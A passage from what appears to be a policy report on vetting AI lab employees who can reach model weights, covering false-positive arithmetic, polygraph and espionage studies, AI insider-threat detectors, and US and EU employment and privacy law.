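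If the same engineer steals out of conviction or to start his own company, there may be no debt and no consultant. The record check then gives no warning, but the last three rows stay the same. Nearly every theft of weights must involve the lab's own systems, but only some leave a trace in a credit file. The lab should therefore pay for activity monitoring first and use outside records as a supplement for the people with the most access. This conclusion is based on reasoning and on thefts of other kinds of secrets.

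Four weeks' warning is also of little use if the company finds the copying only after the employee has left, as xAI says it did with Li. The two-person rule should therefore cover any unusual transfer of weights, so that the lab doesn't depend on an investigator noticing the alert in time.

Monitoring can also damage the trust that staff need to report concerns. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak investigation. Its security team opened their personal phones, according to press reports cited by Huxiu, and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three denied leaking and wrote in an open letter that the dismissals were destroying the company's culture of openness. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, colleagues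 who now expect their phones to be searched may hesitate to tell the security team about a strange job offer, which would not appear in logs or credit files.

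## How often vetting finds the guilty and flags the innocent

Very few employees steal secrets, so even a fairly accurate check flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. How many more depends on the check's sensitivity (the share of malicious insiders it flags), its false-positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags), and the base rate (the share of people checked who are malicious insiders).

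An employer who receives an alert wants to know how likely the flagged person is to be guilty. Bayes' formula gives the answer. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

chance of guilt after a flag = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The first bracket is the share of staff who are guilty and flagged. The second is the share who are flagged, whether guilty or innocent.

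### Flags at the example lab

Suppose 4 of the lab's 4,000 staff are malicious insiders, and a yearly check catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the check flags 3.2 insiders and 199.8 innocent people, so about 1.6% of its 203 flags are correct.

These rates are assumptions, but 5% is realistic for record checks. The US government's continuous vetting produces about 4.5 actionable alerts a year for every 100 people, nearly all of whom are presumably loyal.

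The next table applies the same check to the 200 people who can reach weights, first with one insider among them and then with the same share of insiders as in the whole lab.

| Group | Insiders | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 staff | 4 | 3.2 | 199.8 | 1.6% |
| Weights tier, 1 insider | 1 | 0.8 | 9.95 | 7.4% |
| Weights tier, same base rate as the lab | 0.2 | 0.16 | 9.99 | 1.6% |

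If the tier has one insider, the check produces about 11 flags, and each is more than four times as likely to be right as a flag from checking the whole lab. That improvement comes entirely from the assumption that insiders are five times as common in the tier as in the whole lab. They might be, because a foreign service would focus its recruiting on those 200 people, but nobody has measured it. Checking 200 people instead of 4,000 also cuts the number of innocent people flagged from about 200 to about 10, whatever the base rate.

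A flag from this check still multiplies the odds of guilt by 16, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For someone at the lab, the odds rise from 1:999 to 16:999. That justifies a closer look but is far too weak a reason to dismiss anyone. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%, or about three innocent people flagged in the entire lab.

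A second check can reduce the number of innocent people flagged. If the lab gives the 203 flagged people a different test with the same error rates, about 13 will fail both, and about 20% of those will be guilty. But the lab will then catch only 64% of its insiders instead of 80%. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both treat debt as a warning sign, an innocent person with a large loan will probably fail twice.

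Repeating a check every year has the opposite effect. An innocent employee with a 95% chance of passing one check has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five independent yearly checks. The other 23% get at least one flag, which is about 900 innocent people across the lab, or 45 in the weights tier. In practice the yearly results wouldn't be independent, since the same relatives abroad would show up each time. Fewer people would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged for the same reason every year.

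### The polygraph study

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the best-known study of how often screening catches the guilty and flags the innocent. In a polygraph test, an examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate and other bodily reactions, then infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening test.

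The Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing the test to catch most spies, or a high one to avoid flagging loyal staff.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that a failed test is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
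| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an official who declared all 10,000 loyal without testing anyone would be right 99.9% of the time. A company therefore learns almost nothing from a vendor who advertises only the overall accuracy of a vetting product.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the table suggests. The Council drew on 57 studies, all of which tested polygraphs on questions about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer. An honest employee knows whether they took a particular file yesterday, but may not be sure whether they have ever given secrets to an unauthorised person.

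The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. An AI company is somewhat better able to follow up on its own checks. If a credit alert flags an engineer and the logs are complete, the security team can see whether she has opened or copied weights without a reason.

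The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With the Council's low threshold, that would reduce the number of loyal staff who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer.

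### Americans who spied

The arithmetic uses hypothetical insiders. The best public data on real ones come from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, or tried to. When they began, 138 of them, about two-thirds, held a security clearance and so had passed the government's vetting. Another 62 did not hold one, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

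Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, never had classified access, but for decades she transcribed secrets for Cuba that her husband brought home from the State Department. Even an AI company that carefully vets the engineers who can reach its weights can't vet everyone they live with.

Most of the cleared spies seem to have decided to spy only after the government cleared them. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study of 150 cases, concludes that very few people apply for access intending to spy, though it gives no exact number. *Personnel Security*, a chapter in the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report on government secrecy, names two men who were already foreign agents when they were hired and calls them rare exceptions. Others like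 them who were never caught may be missing from the public record.

Later checks missed some spies too. Repeating a check does not help much if a spy can get past it the same way each time. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six people who gained or kept clearances while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling secrets, even though he lived lavishly and gave conflicting explanations for it.

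A more encouraging case is David Boone, an Army codebreaker who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, investigators noticed his debts and revoked his access, and he left the Army in 1991. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. The check removed his access without identifying him as a spy, so a count of caught spies would leave out this benefit.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 spies had shown at least one problem covered by the government's clearance guidelines. Foreign attachments were the most common, at 44%, followed by debts that made the person willing to sell secrets, at 39%. About 27% drank too much, and the same share used illegal drugs.

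The study had no comparison group of loyal employees, so the false-positive rate that goes with its apparent 80% sensitivity is unknown. Suppose half of the example lab's innocent staff have at least one such problem, which is plausible at a company with many foreign-born engineers. Flagging everyone with a problem would then flag 3.2 insiders and 1,998 innocent people, so only 0.16% of flags would be correct. Herbig and Wiskoff say these factors cannot predict espionage on their own.

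Herbig reports that money was a motive for 28% of those who began spying from 1990 onwards, down from 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second, at 22%, and 68% of this group were not paid. Financial checks are therefore a poor way to find many of today's spies. Heuer reports in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had volunteered to spy or joined a close friend who had.

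Vetting can contribute to a betrayal. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, had heavy debts after his marriage failed. He feared that he would lose his clearance and his job when he was reinvestigated, so he offered secrets to the Soviets to raise money. The FBI intercepted him. He might have changed his mind if staff who disclosed debts had been promised help.

These studies show how low the base rate could be at AI companies, though they can't establish it. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, counts 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985, an exceptionally high number for two years. About 4.3 million people held Pentagon clearances in 1985. Even if all 20 were among them, that is about one arrest a year for every 430,000 people. At that rate, a company of 4,000 would average one arrest about every 107 years. If the authorities catch only one spy in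 ten, the company would average one spy about every 11 years. In that time, a yearly check with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag people about 2,150 times.

The rate at AI companies is probably higher, because the known cases come from a much smaller workforce and include theft for private gain. An estimate of four insiders among 4,000 staff could still be far too high or too low.

### Ames, Montes and Snowden

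Three of the most famous American cases show different ways to get past vetting.

Aldrich Ames was a career CIA officer who sold Moscow the names of Soviet officials secretly working for the United States. He spied for nine years before his arrest in 1994. The KGB paid him so much that a check on his spending might have exposed the payments, and Congress responded by requiring people with access to particularly sensitive secrets to disclose their finances. *Personnel Security* reports that nearly all members of the government's personnel security committee doubted the new disclosure form would help much.

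Ana Montes was a rare example of a plant, someone who was already working for a foreign government when she was hired. Herbig describes how a fellow student who worked for Cuba recruited her in 1984, before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. The two women travelled secretly to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes then reported to Cuba for 17 years. Her good performance at work was not evidence of loyalty, since she received an intelligence award while she was spying. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) includes a photograph of her receiving it from George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence.

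Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor at the National Security Agency, gave a large collection of its documents to journalists in 2013. Herbig counts him among the leakers, who differ from classic spies because they give secrets to the press or the public. Snowden says he acted on principle, a motive that financial checks can't detect.

The polygraph has also helped catch a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia, failed a routine test in October 1995. The result prompted surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him 13 months later. The CIA treated the failed test as a reason to look for better evidence, as the National Research Council later recommended.

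### Newer attempts to predict insiders

Most of the recent research is on detecting insider threats from staff activity on company systems, and much of it now uses AI. The same arithmetic applies to this monitoring. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) warns that when harmful activity is rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm an analyst with false alerts. It therefore evaluates a detector mainly by the share of its alerts that are correct and the share of threats it finds.

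Some impressive headline results look weaker at a realistic base rate. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes a test using synthetic computer logs, with four threats hidden among 381 ordinary logs. One language model found all four threats but also raised 39 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms were right. Threats made up about 1% of the logs, ten times the base rate assumed for the example lab. If the model made errors at the same rates among the lab's 4,000 employees, it would flag about 413 people, and only 1% of its flags would be right.

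*AI-Driven IRM* (2025) reports that an AI scoring system cut false positives from 42% to 17% and raised detection from 65% to 85%. At the example lab, the improved system would still wrongly flag about 680 people to catch three or four. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, because a system that detects 85% of threats should miss 15%, but the paper gives 12%.

A system can also produce few false alarms because it rarely raises any alarm. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a method that cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 by requiring stronger evidence. A comparison method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but detected almost nothing. The test used the CERT collection, the field's standard data on insider threats. Flynt (2026) points out in *OrgForge-IT* that this data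 is synthetic, although the framework paper describes it as a real company's.

Results on CERT may overstate how well detection methods work. Flynt cites research in which existing methods scored an average of 0.99 out of 1 on CERT but 0.83 on a newer synthetic collection. Flynt's own test gave ten language models 51 days of records from an invented company with three insiders. Two models reached equally accurate final verdicts, but when they first sorted the records, one had a false-positive rate of 2% and the other 81%. A company that compared only the final verdicts could miss this difference and choose the model with the 81% rate.

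A lab might reduce false alarms by planting a decoy, such as a fake weights file that no honest employee has a reason to open, and watching who opens it. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) studies such decoys with a mathematical model and finds that catching 99% of malicious insiders does not guarantee an acceptable rate of false detections. Waiting for several suspicious contacts before raising an alarm doesn't always help, because to keep catching 99%, the employer may have to change how many decoys it uses or how long it watches, which gives innocent people more chances to trigger one by accident.

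Colleagues' suspicions can also mislead. *HBEE* (2026) simulated a company whose staff were played by language models. Its results imply that if the real insider adapts, a system that flags the people their peers suspect most could disproportionately flag innocent staff. The paper notes that the effects of illness, family trouble or neurodivergence can resemble the behaviour of an insider threat. These findings come from a simulation, and Jack Teixeira's colleagues had noticed the right man. Still, the findings are a good reason to ask colleagues what they saw someone do rather than whom they distrust.

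None of these studies tested its method on a large group of real employees with known insider threats among them. Better AI models may well reduce the errors, but a company should measure a tool's false-positive rate on its own staff before trusting it. It can do this by running the tool silently for a few months and having investigators review a sample of the flags.

### Whether vetting deters

A defender of vetting could reply that these figures leave out its main benefit, deterrence. Some would-be thieves may never apply because they expect a check, and some employees may stay honest because they fear getting caught. Heuer calls that fear one of the foundations of security, along with moral values and loyalty, but he doesn't test how strong it is.

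The National Research Council thought, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, that polygraph screening probably had "some utility" for deterring violations and drawing out admissions. The effect depends on what people believe about the test, so even an inaccurate machine could deter violations. Polygraph screening could also make officials overconfident and careless about other protections.

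The evidence on admissions is stronger than the evidence on deterrence. *Personnel Security* cites a PERSEREC study of background investigations that had uncovered incriminating information, which found that in 81% of them the person under investigation had supplied such information in the interview or on the questionnaire. The National Security Agency told the White House in 1993 that more than 95% of its information about people who failed to meet clearance guidelines came from admissions during the polygraph process. An interview is therefore worth doing to find ordinary problems. But a spy can keep quiet, and some of the admissions may have had little to do with security.

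It is harder to show that checks keep bad applicants away. Officials quoted in *Personnel Security* say that they do, but agencies have no record of spies who never applied. At one agency, about 10% of applicants withdrew after applying for a clearance, often because they could not wait any longer. Counting every withdrawal as a deterred risk would wrongly include good candidates. The National Research Council also warned that agencies could lose highly skilled people who feared a false accusation.

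A lab also can't measure deterrence by counting the insiders its check catches. If the example lab's check deterred two of its four insiders, it would catch 1.6 of the other two on average and still wrongly flag about 200 people. The chance that a flag is right would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, even though the lab would be safer. An experiment would have to compare thefts among people who did and did not expect a check, and thefts are too rare for any single company to learn much this way.

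The cheapest deterrent is probably to tell applicants and staff that the company logs every access to weights and requires a second person to approve each copy. If the company really does both, the warning doesn't depend on people believing that lie detectors work, and it gives honest people little reason to fear a false accusation.

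## What US employment and privacy law allows

A private company in San Francisco can lawfully run many of the checks in a clearance investigation, but it usually has to warn people first, let them see what it found and show that the check is relevant to the job. It must comply with federal, California and city rules.

Suppose the example lab wants to hire a systems administrator named Owen for its weights tier in San Francisco. He was convicted of theft nine years ago, has fallen behind on a loan and once marched in a protest against frontier AI. A clearance investigator could ask about all three, but the lab can use only some of them.

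### Reports from outside investigators

Despite its name, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers reports on someone's character, reputation or way of life that an employer buys from a firm that regularly compiles them. These include criminal record searches and interviews with acquaintances.

The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* sets out the steps. The lab must first tell Owen, in a standalone document, that it may obtain a report, and he must agree in writing. If the lab plans to reject him because of the report, it must first give him a copy and a summary of his rights. Owen can then object that, for example, the debt belongs to another man with the same name. If the lab still rejects him, it must tell him which firm supplied the report and how to dispute it.

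None of this applies when the lab's own staff phone his former managers, although California bars the staff from asking about his past pay. If they search court files or other public records, California generally entitles him to a copy of what they find unless he waives that right.

The federal act exempts investigations of suspected misconduct at work from these steps, which would alert the employee. If an administrator requests access he doesn't need and then copies files at night, the lab can hire an outside investigator without telling him. The exemption limits who may see the findings and doesn't cover investigations of a person's creditworthiness. If the lab then dismisses him, it must give him a summary of the findings but need not name the investigator's sources.

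The carve-out also covers checks on compliance with an employer's existing written policies. *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations*, an article by the employment law firm Littler, suggests that this could include audits of computer systems. A lab might therefore write a policy on foreign contacts and investigate, without telling staff, whether they all follow it. That would be risky in California, because the state's matching exception requires the employer to suspect the particular person.

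Companies cannot use the act's national security exception. Only a federal agency can, and only in an investigation that concerns the loss of classified information or access to it. The agency still needs the person's consent to obtain the report. The exception only lets it delay giving the person a copy until the investigation no longer requires secrecy.

### California's rules and repeated checks

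California also has its own Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The act covers information from any source, while the federal rules on "investigative" reports cover only information from personal interviews, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to the state's employment law.

Under California Civil Code section 1786.16, the lab must tell Owen the name of the investigating firm and the nature and scope of the investigation. It must also give him a box to tick if he wants a copy of the report. If he ticks it, the lab must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, even if it plans to hire him.

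Someone who sues over a mistake on these forms can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, although the minimum does not apply in class actions. If all 200 people in the weights tier worked in California, received a faulty form and sued separately, the lab could owe $2 million plus legal fees. Combining the federal and state disclosures in one document is an easy mistake. Seyfarth describes a 2019 case in which a federal appeals court found an employer's form unlawful partly because it included extra state disclosures.

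The lab also wants to repeat its checks after hiring. Under federal law, one signed consent form can cover checks throughout someone's employment. *Section 604(b)(2) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1998), a Federal Trade Commission staff letter, takes this view, as long as the form makes the duration clear. A federal appeals court later sided with a nursing home that had fired Lisa Kelchner, an employee of 19 years, for refusing to sign such a form, according to Business Management Daily's *You can obtain blanket consent for employee credit reports at any time*.

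California law is less clear. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019) called it "ambiguous" whether one consent covers later reports. The bill originally would have let any employer obtain a single consent for repeated reports, but an amendment limited it to ride-hailing companies. The current version of the California Civil Code section on employers dates from 2010. SHRM, a human resources association, takes the stricter view that California requires new consent for each report.

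The lab can comply with that view if it rechecks people on a schedule. Screening 200 people twice a year, as RAND's 2024 report recommends, would take 400 signatures a year. The forms would warn people that a check was coming, but a week's notice isn't enough to hide a bankruptcy. The stricter view may rule out a commercial version of the government's continuous vetting. A lab that buys such a service anyway should at least verify each alert before acting on it and limit who sees it, as Bloomberg Law's *Employers Need to Grasp Risks of Continuous Monitoring Services* advises.

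### Does disclosure defeat a counterintelligence check?

In *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons (2026) asked the US Senate Judiciary Committee to override California's act. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies resist economic espionage. He argued that the act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He wants Congress to give technology companies federal authority to run such checks.

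Lyons has a point that a report naming the front company or contact that aroused suspicion would show a foreign service how to prepare the next applicant it plants. But he gave no example of this happening, and the act is narrower than his testimony implies. It doesn't forbid the check, and it covers only reports by outside firms, so the lab's own investigators can interview Owen and write an assessment without being subject to it. It also makes an exception when the employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing.

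Overriding the California act would not achieve what Lyons wants either. Congress would also have to amend the federal act, which requires the lab to give Owen a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting him because of it.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) makes a more limited proposal, under which Congress would override only the procedural requirements of California's act and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. Alternatively, the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and just advise the lab on whether to grant access.

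Either way, employees would lose the disclosure and the copy of the report, and without these an employee might never learn that an investigator had confused her with somebody else. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act Basics* (2019) says California's act is meant to ensure that personal information is handled fairly, particularly in reports for jobs, insurance and housing. People who lose a government clearance normally get written reasons and an appeal. A company freed from the disclosure rules could keep its investigations secret, as the government does, without having to offer either safeguard, and *Just Security* does not propose a replacement for them.

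The federal exception for misconduct investigations offers a better compromise. Congress could let a lab withhold its sources and methods when it vets employees for the few jobs with access to model weights, but still require it to give them a summary of the findings and a chance to respond. An innocent employee could then correct a mistake, and a spy would learn less.

### Criminal records

The lab may not ask about Owen's criminal record, or search for it online, until it has made him a conditional offer. The California Civil Rights Council's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a late draft of the state's rules, exempts employers that must run the check by law, but no such law covers AI labs. The final rules took effect in October 2023, and state enforcement has since increased, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

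Even after the offer, an employer may not consider records such as juvenile cases, sealed or dismissed convictions, and most arrests that did not lead to a conviction. It may consider an arrest if the person is awaiting trial, so the lab could act on some, but not all, of the arrest alerts that the Pentagon's vetting agency receives.

San Francisco's *Fair Chance Ordinance* also bars employers from considering most convictions more than seven years old, so the lab would have to ignore Owen's theft conviction even if he brought it up himself.

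If the conviction were five years old, the lab could consider it but could not reject him automatically. State rules require an individual assessment of how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. The conviction must have a direct and adverse relationship with the duties. For someone who guards servers, stealing servers from a former employer would probably meet that test, but drink-driving probably would not.

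The lab would then have to send him its preliminary decision and the report. He would have at least five business days to reply under state law and seven calendar days under city law, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Since 10 August 2026 the city has also required the employer to confirm receipt of his reply within 14 days and to give a final decision within 30. If he makes a reasonable case that the conviction has no direct bearing on the job, the lab must withdraw its preliminary decision, according to Simmons, Kaldor and colleagues in *Effective August 10, 2026, the Amended San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance*.

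The city's ordinance protects current employees as well as applicants. The state rules also stop an employer from avoiding the process by letting someone start work first. New staff at the example lab, who begin as model users while their longer checks continue, therefore still have an applicant's rights.

These rules exist because many people have a criminal record. About one in five Californians has one, and they are disproportionately people of color, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 809*. The rules probably weaken security only a little, since nothing in the known AI cases suggests that an old conviction would have identified a thief.

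### Debts and credit reports

The California Labor Code bars most employers from using credit reports, with exceptions for certain jobs. One exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets or other confidential information, according to vLex's *California Imposes New Background Check Requirements On California Employers*. The information must have economic value because it is secret, and the company must make reasonable efforts to protect it. Unreleased model weights should easily qualify, so the lab can check Owen's credit. It probably could not justify the same check on a receptionist. The ban does not cover reports that only verify income or employment.

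California Civil Code section 1785.20.5 requires the lab to tell Owen in writing which exception it is relying on and to offer him a free copy of the report. The lab may also need to follow the state's rules on investigative reports, because the California Supreme Court held in 2018 that the state's acts on credit reports and investigative reports can both apply to a single report (case cited in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025).

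The missed loan payments entitle the lab to ask questions, but on their own they are a poor reason to reject him. The law gives bankruptcy special protection. *Keeping Credit Information Private*, from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), says an employer can't discriminate against someone solely because they filed for bankruptcy. CalChamber extends this to job applicants, but several federal appeals courts have held that the statute protects only people a private employer has already hired. A bankruptcy alert about a current employee should therefore lead to a conversation and perhaps a check of recent access logs.

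### Polygraphs

An AI lab usually can't screen staff with lie detector tests the way the CIA does. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains that the Employee Polygraph Protection Act generally bars private employers from using these tests on applicants or staff. The federal government may still test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes.

The main exception for a lab is an investigation of a specific loss, and the U.S. Code lists theft and industrial espionage among the examples. If someone had copied weights, the lab could ask an employee to take a polygraph test only if they had access and the lab reasonably suspected them. The lab would first have to describe the loss, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion in a signed statement, according to the Department of Labor. It can't dismiss anyone for the result, or for refusing the test,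 without other evidence.

Stricter state rules still apply, according to an archived Department of Labor page. California forbids private employers to require a polygraph as a condition of employment, so in San Francisco the test has to be voluntary. The lab loses very little from the ban, because polygraph screening would flag many innocent people.

### Health, drugs and politics

A lab that copied the government's questionnaire would ask about mental health. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making an offer. After the offer, an employer may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, and California also requires the questions to be job-related and necessary to the business. The lab would struggle to show that a history of depression makes an administrator more likely to steal weights. It should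 leave the question out and ask managers to report worrying conduct.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act generally bars employers from asking about genetic tests or illnesses in the family, so vetting questions about relatives must not cover their health. An outside firm can include medical information in an employment report only if the information is relevant and the person has specifically agreed in writing.

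Questions about drug use also need to be narrower. California protects most workers' off-duty cannabis use but exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, according to slides from the law firm Fisher Phillips. A lab's private vetting would not qualify its staff for that exemption.

California's Labor Code also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and courts have read "political" to include support for a cause. Owen's protest march is therefore a risky subject for the lab. Recruiters may target staff who share his worries, as RAND warned, but a list of such employees would be legally risky, and most of the people on it would be honest. The lab can instead forbid all staff to share confidential information and ask them to report outsiders who seek it. Separate rules protect whistleblowers.

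The lab may read Owen's public social media posts, but if it pays a firm to do so, the rules on background reports apply. It can't demand his passwords or make him open a private account for it to read. But it may ask an employee for private posts that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

### Logs and automated decisions

The law puts few limits on the most useful measure, which is logging who opens, copies or moves weights on the lab's own systems, especially if staff have agreed to it in writing. California generally prohibits recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone involved. The state constitution's right to privacy also binds private companies. Courts weigh how intrusive a search is against the reason for it, so a log of weight transfers is much easier to defend than a search of someone's phone.

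Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees and applicants the same rights over their data as customers have. The lab must tell them what it collects and why, and they can ask to see, correct or delete it, with exceptions. An employee might be able to obtain parts of an in-house vetting file this way, which is another reason overriding only the investigative reports act would not guarantee that the file stays secret.

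Since 1 January 2026, new rules under the privacy act have required a company to assess the privacy risks before it starts certain kinds of processing, such as using software to observe employees systematically and infer how reliable they are. Insider-risk tools that build a profile of each person's behaviour seem to fit this description. The company has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues.

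From 1 January 2027, a company has further duties if it uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions such as hiring and dismissal. It must tell people before using the software, explain the result on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. It may withhold details that would help someone defeat its security.

The lab can avoid most of these duties if an investigator, rather than the software, makes the decision. The investigator has to understand the software's score, look at other evidence and have the authority to overrule the score. An investigator who approves every recommendation would not meet this standard.

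### Checks that affect some groups more than others

A check can be illegal even if nobody intends to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, prohibits practices that disproportionately exclude people of a particular race, color, religion, sex or national origin (known as disparate impact) unless the employer has a good enough reason.

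Suppose the lab rejects everyone with a seriously overdue debt. Over several years, 90 of 100 white candidates pass, and 35 of 50 Black candidates do. The pass rates are 90% and 70%, so the rate for Black candidates is about 78% of the rate for white candidates. Under a rule of thumb in 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 80% is a sign of disparate impact.

The lab could still defend the rule by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It would argue that debt makes people easier to bribe, but its evidence would be weak because the Pentagon's studies of spies had no comparison group. Even if the lab met this test, the candidates would win if they could show that it had refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. They might point to activity logs and two-person approval. Reviewing each debt individually, and only for the 200 people who can reach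 weights, would be much easier to defend than automatic rejection.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. But the order did not change the statute, so rejected candidates can still sue once the commission gives them notice of their right to do so.

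California's own employment law still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and the California Civil Rights Council expressly applies this principle to criminal records. People have three years to complain to the state. A lab that relaxed its testing because of the federal change would be taking a considerable risk.

### Title VII's national security exception

Title VII has an exception that lets an employer reject an applicant or dismiss an employee who does not meet a national security requirement for the job, provided the requirement comes from a government security programme under a federal statute or executive order. For example, a defence contractor can use the exception when an engineer fails to get the clearance that a classified project requires. A requirement that an AI lab writes into its own hiring policy does not qualify, even if the policy cites national security.

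California's employment law has a similar exception for state or federal security regulations. Neither exception covers a voluntary vetting scheme, even one that closely resembles a clearance.

That could change if the federal government became more involved. *Just Security* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies. Such help probably does not amount to a legal requirement, so a lab that rejected someone on an agency's advice might still have to defend the decision under the ordinary rules. The lab would have a much stronger defence if a federal rule made vetting compulsory for people who can reach weights.

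The table applies to the example lab's San Francisco staff. Questions about citizenship and foreign relatives also fall under the law on national origin.

| Check | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to former managers by the lab's own staff | Allowed | No questions about past pay |
| Limits on access; two-person approval | Allowed | None specific to vetting |
| Logs of activity on company systems | Allowed with steps | Notice to staff; a risk assessment if software profiles them |
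| Background report from an outside firm | Allowed with steps | Separate disclosure forms, written consent, and a copy before rejection |
| Repeated background reports | Allowed with steps | New consent each time is the safe course |
| Secret outside investigation | Allowed with steps | Suspicion of a particular person; no credit check; a summary after dismissal |
| Criminal record | Allowed with steps | Conditional offer first; individual assessment; most convictions over seven years old excluded |
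| Credit report | Allowed with steps | Only for listed jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Medical questions | Allowed with steps | After an offer, and only if job-related and necessary |
| Dismissal or rejection based on software | Allowed with steps | Notice, explanation and often an opt-out or appeal from 2027, unless a person really decides |
| Polygraph after a theft | Allowed with steps | Reasonable suspicion, a written statement and a voluntary test |
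| Polygraph for routine screening | Barred | No exception for AI labs |
| Genetic tests and family medical history | Barred | Narrow exceptions unrelated to vetting |
| Passwords to personal social media | Barred | The lab may request relevant posts in a misconduct investigation |
| Penalties for off-duty political activity | Barred | The lab may still punish leaks of confidential information |

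## What EU and UK data protection law allows

Most outside background checks in San Francisco start with a signed consent form. Such a form has almost no legal value in Paris or London, so the example lab needs another justification for nearly everything it wants to know about its staff there.

The governing law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Both versions protect the lab's staff in Europe regardless of nationality, so an American engineer in Paris has the same rights as a French one. For the most serious breaches, EU regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

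Suppose the lab wants to hire two more administrators for its weights tier, Claire in Paris and Tom in London. Like Owen, the applicant in San Francisco, both were convicted of theft nine years ago, made late payments on a loan and joined a march against frontier AI. Claire and Tom each received 18 months in prison for the theft.

### Why consent rarely counts

A company may handle personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR only if it has a lawful basis. The EU version lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or somebody else.

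Consent must be freely given, and people who need a job can seldom say no. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work that consent is invalid if an employee could suffer for refusing. Consent must also be revocable, so an employee who validly consented to vetting could still end it at any time.

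The contract basis covers tasks such as paying an employee's salary, and the legal-obligation basis covers checks that a statute requires, such as confirming her right to work. Neither covers checking her debts, so most vetting depends on the legitimate-interests basis.

### The legitimate-interests test

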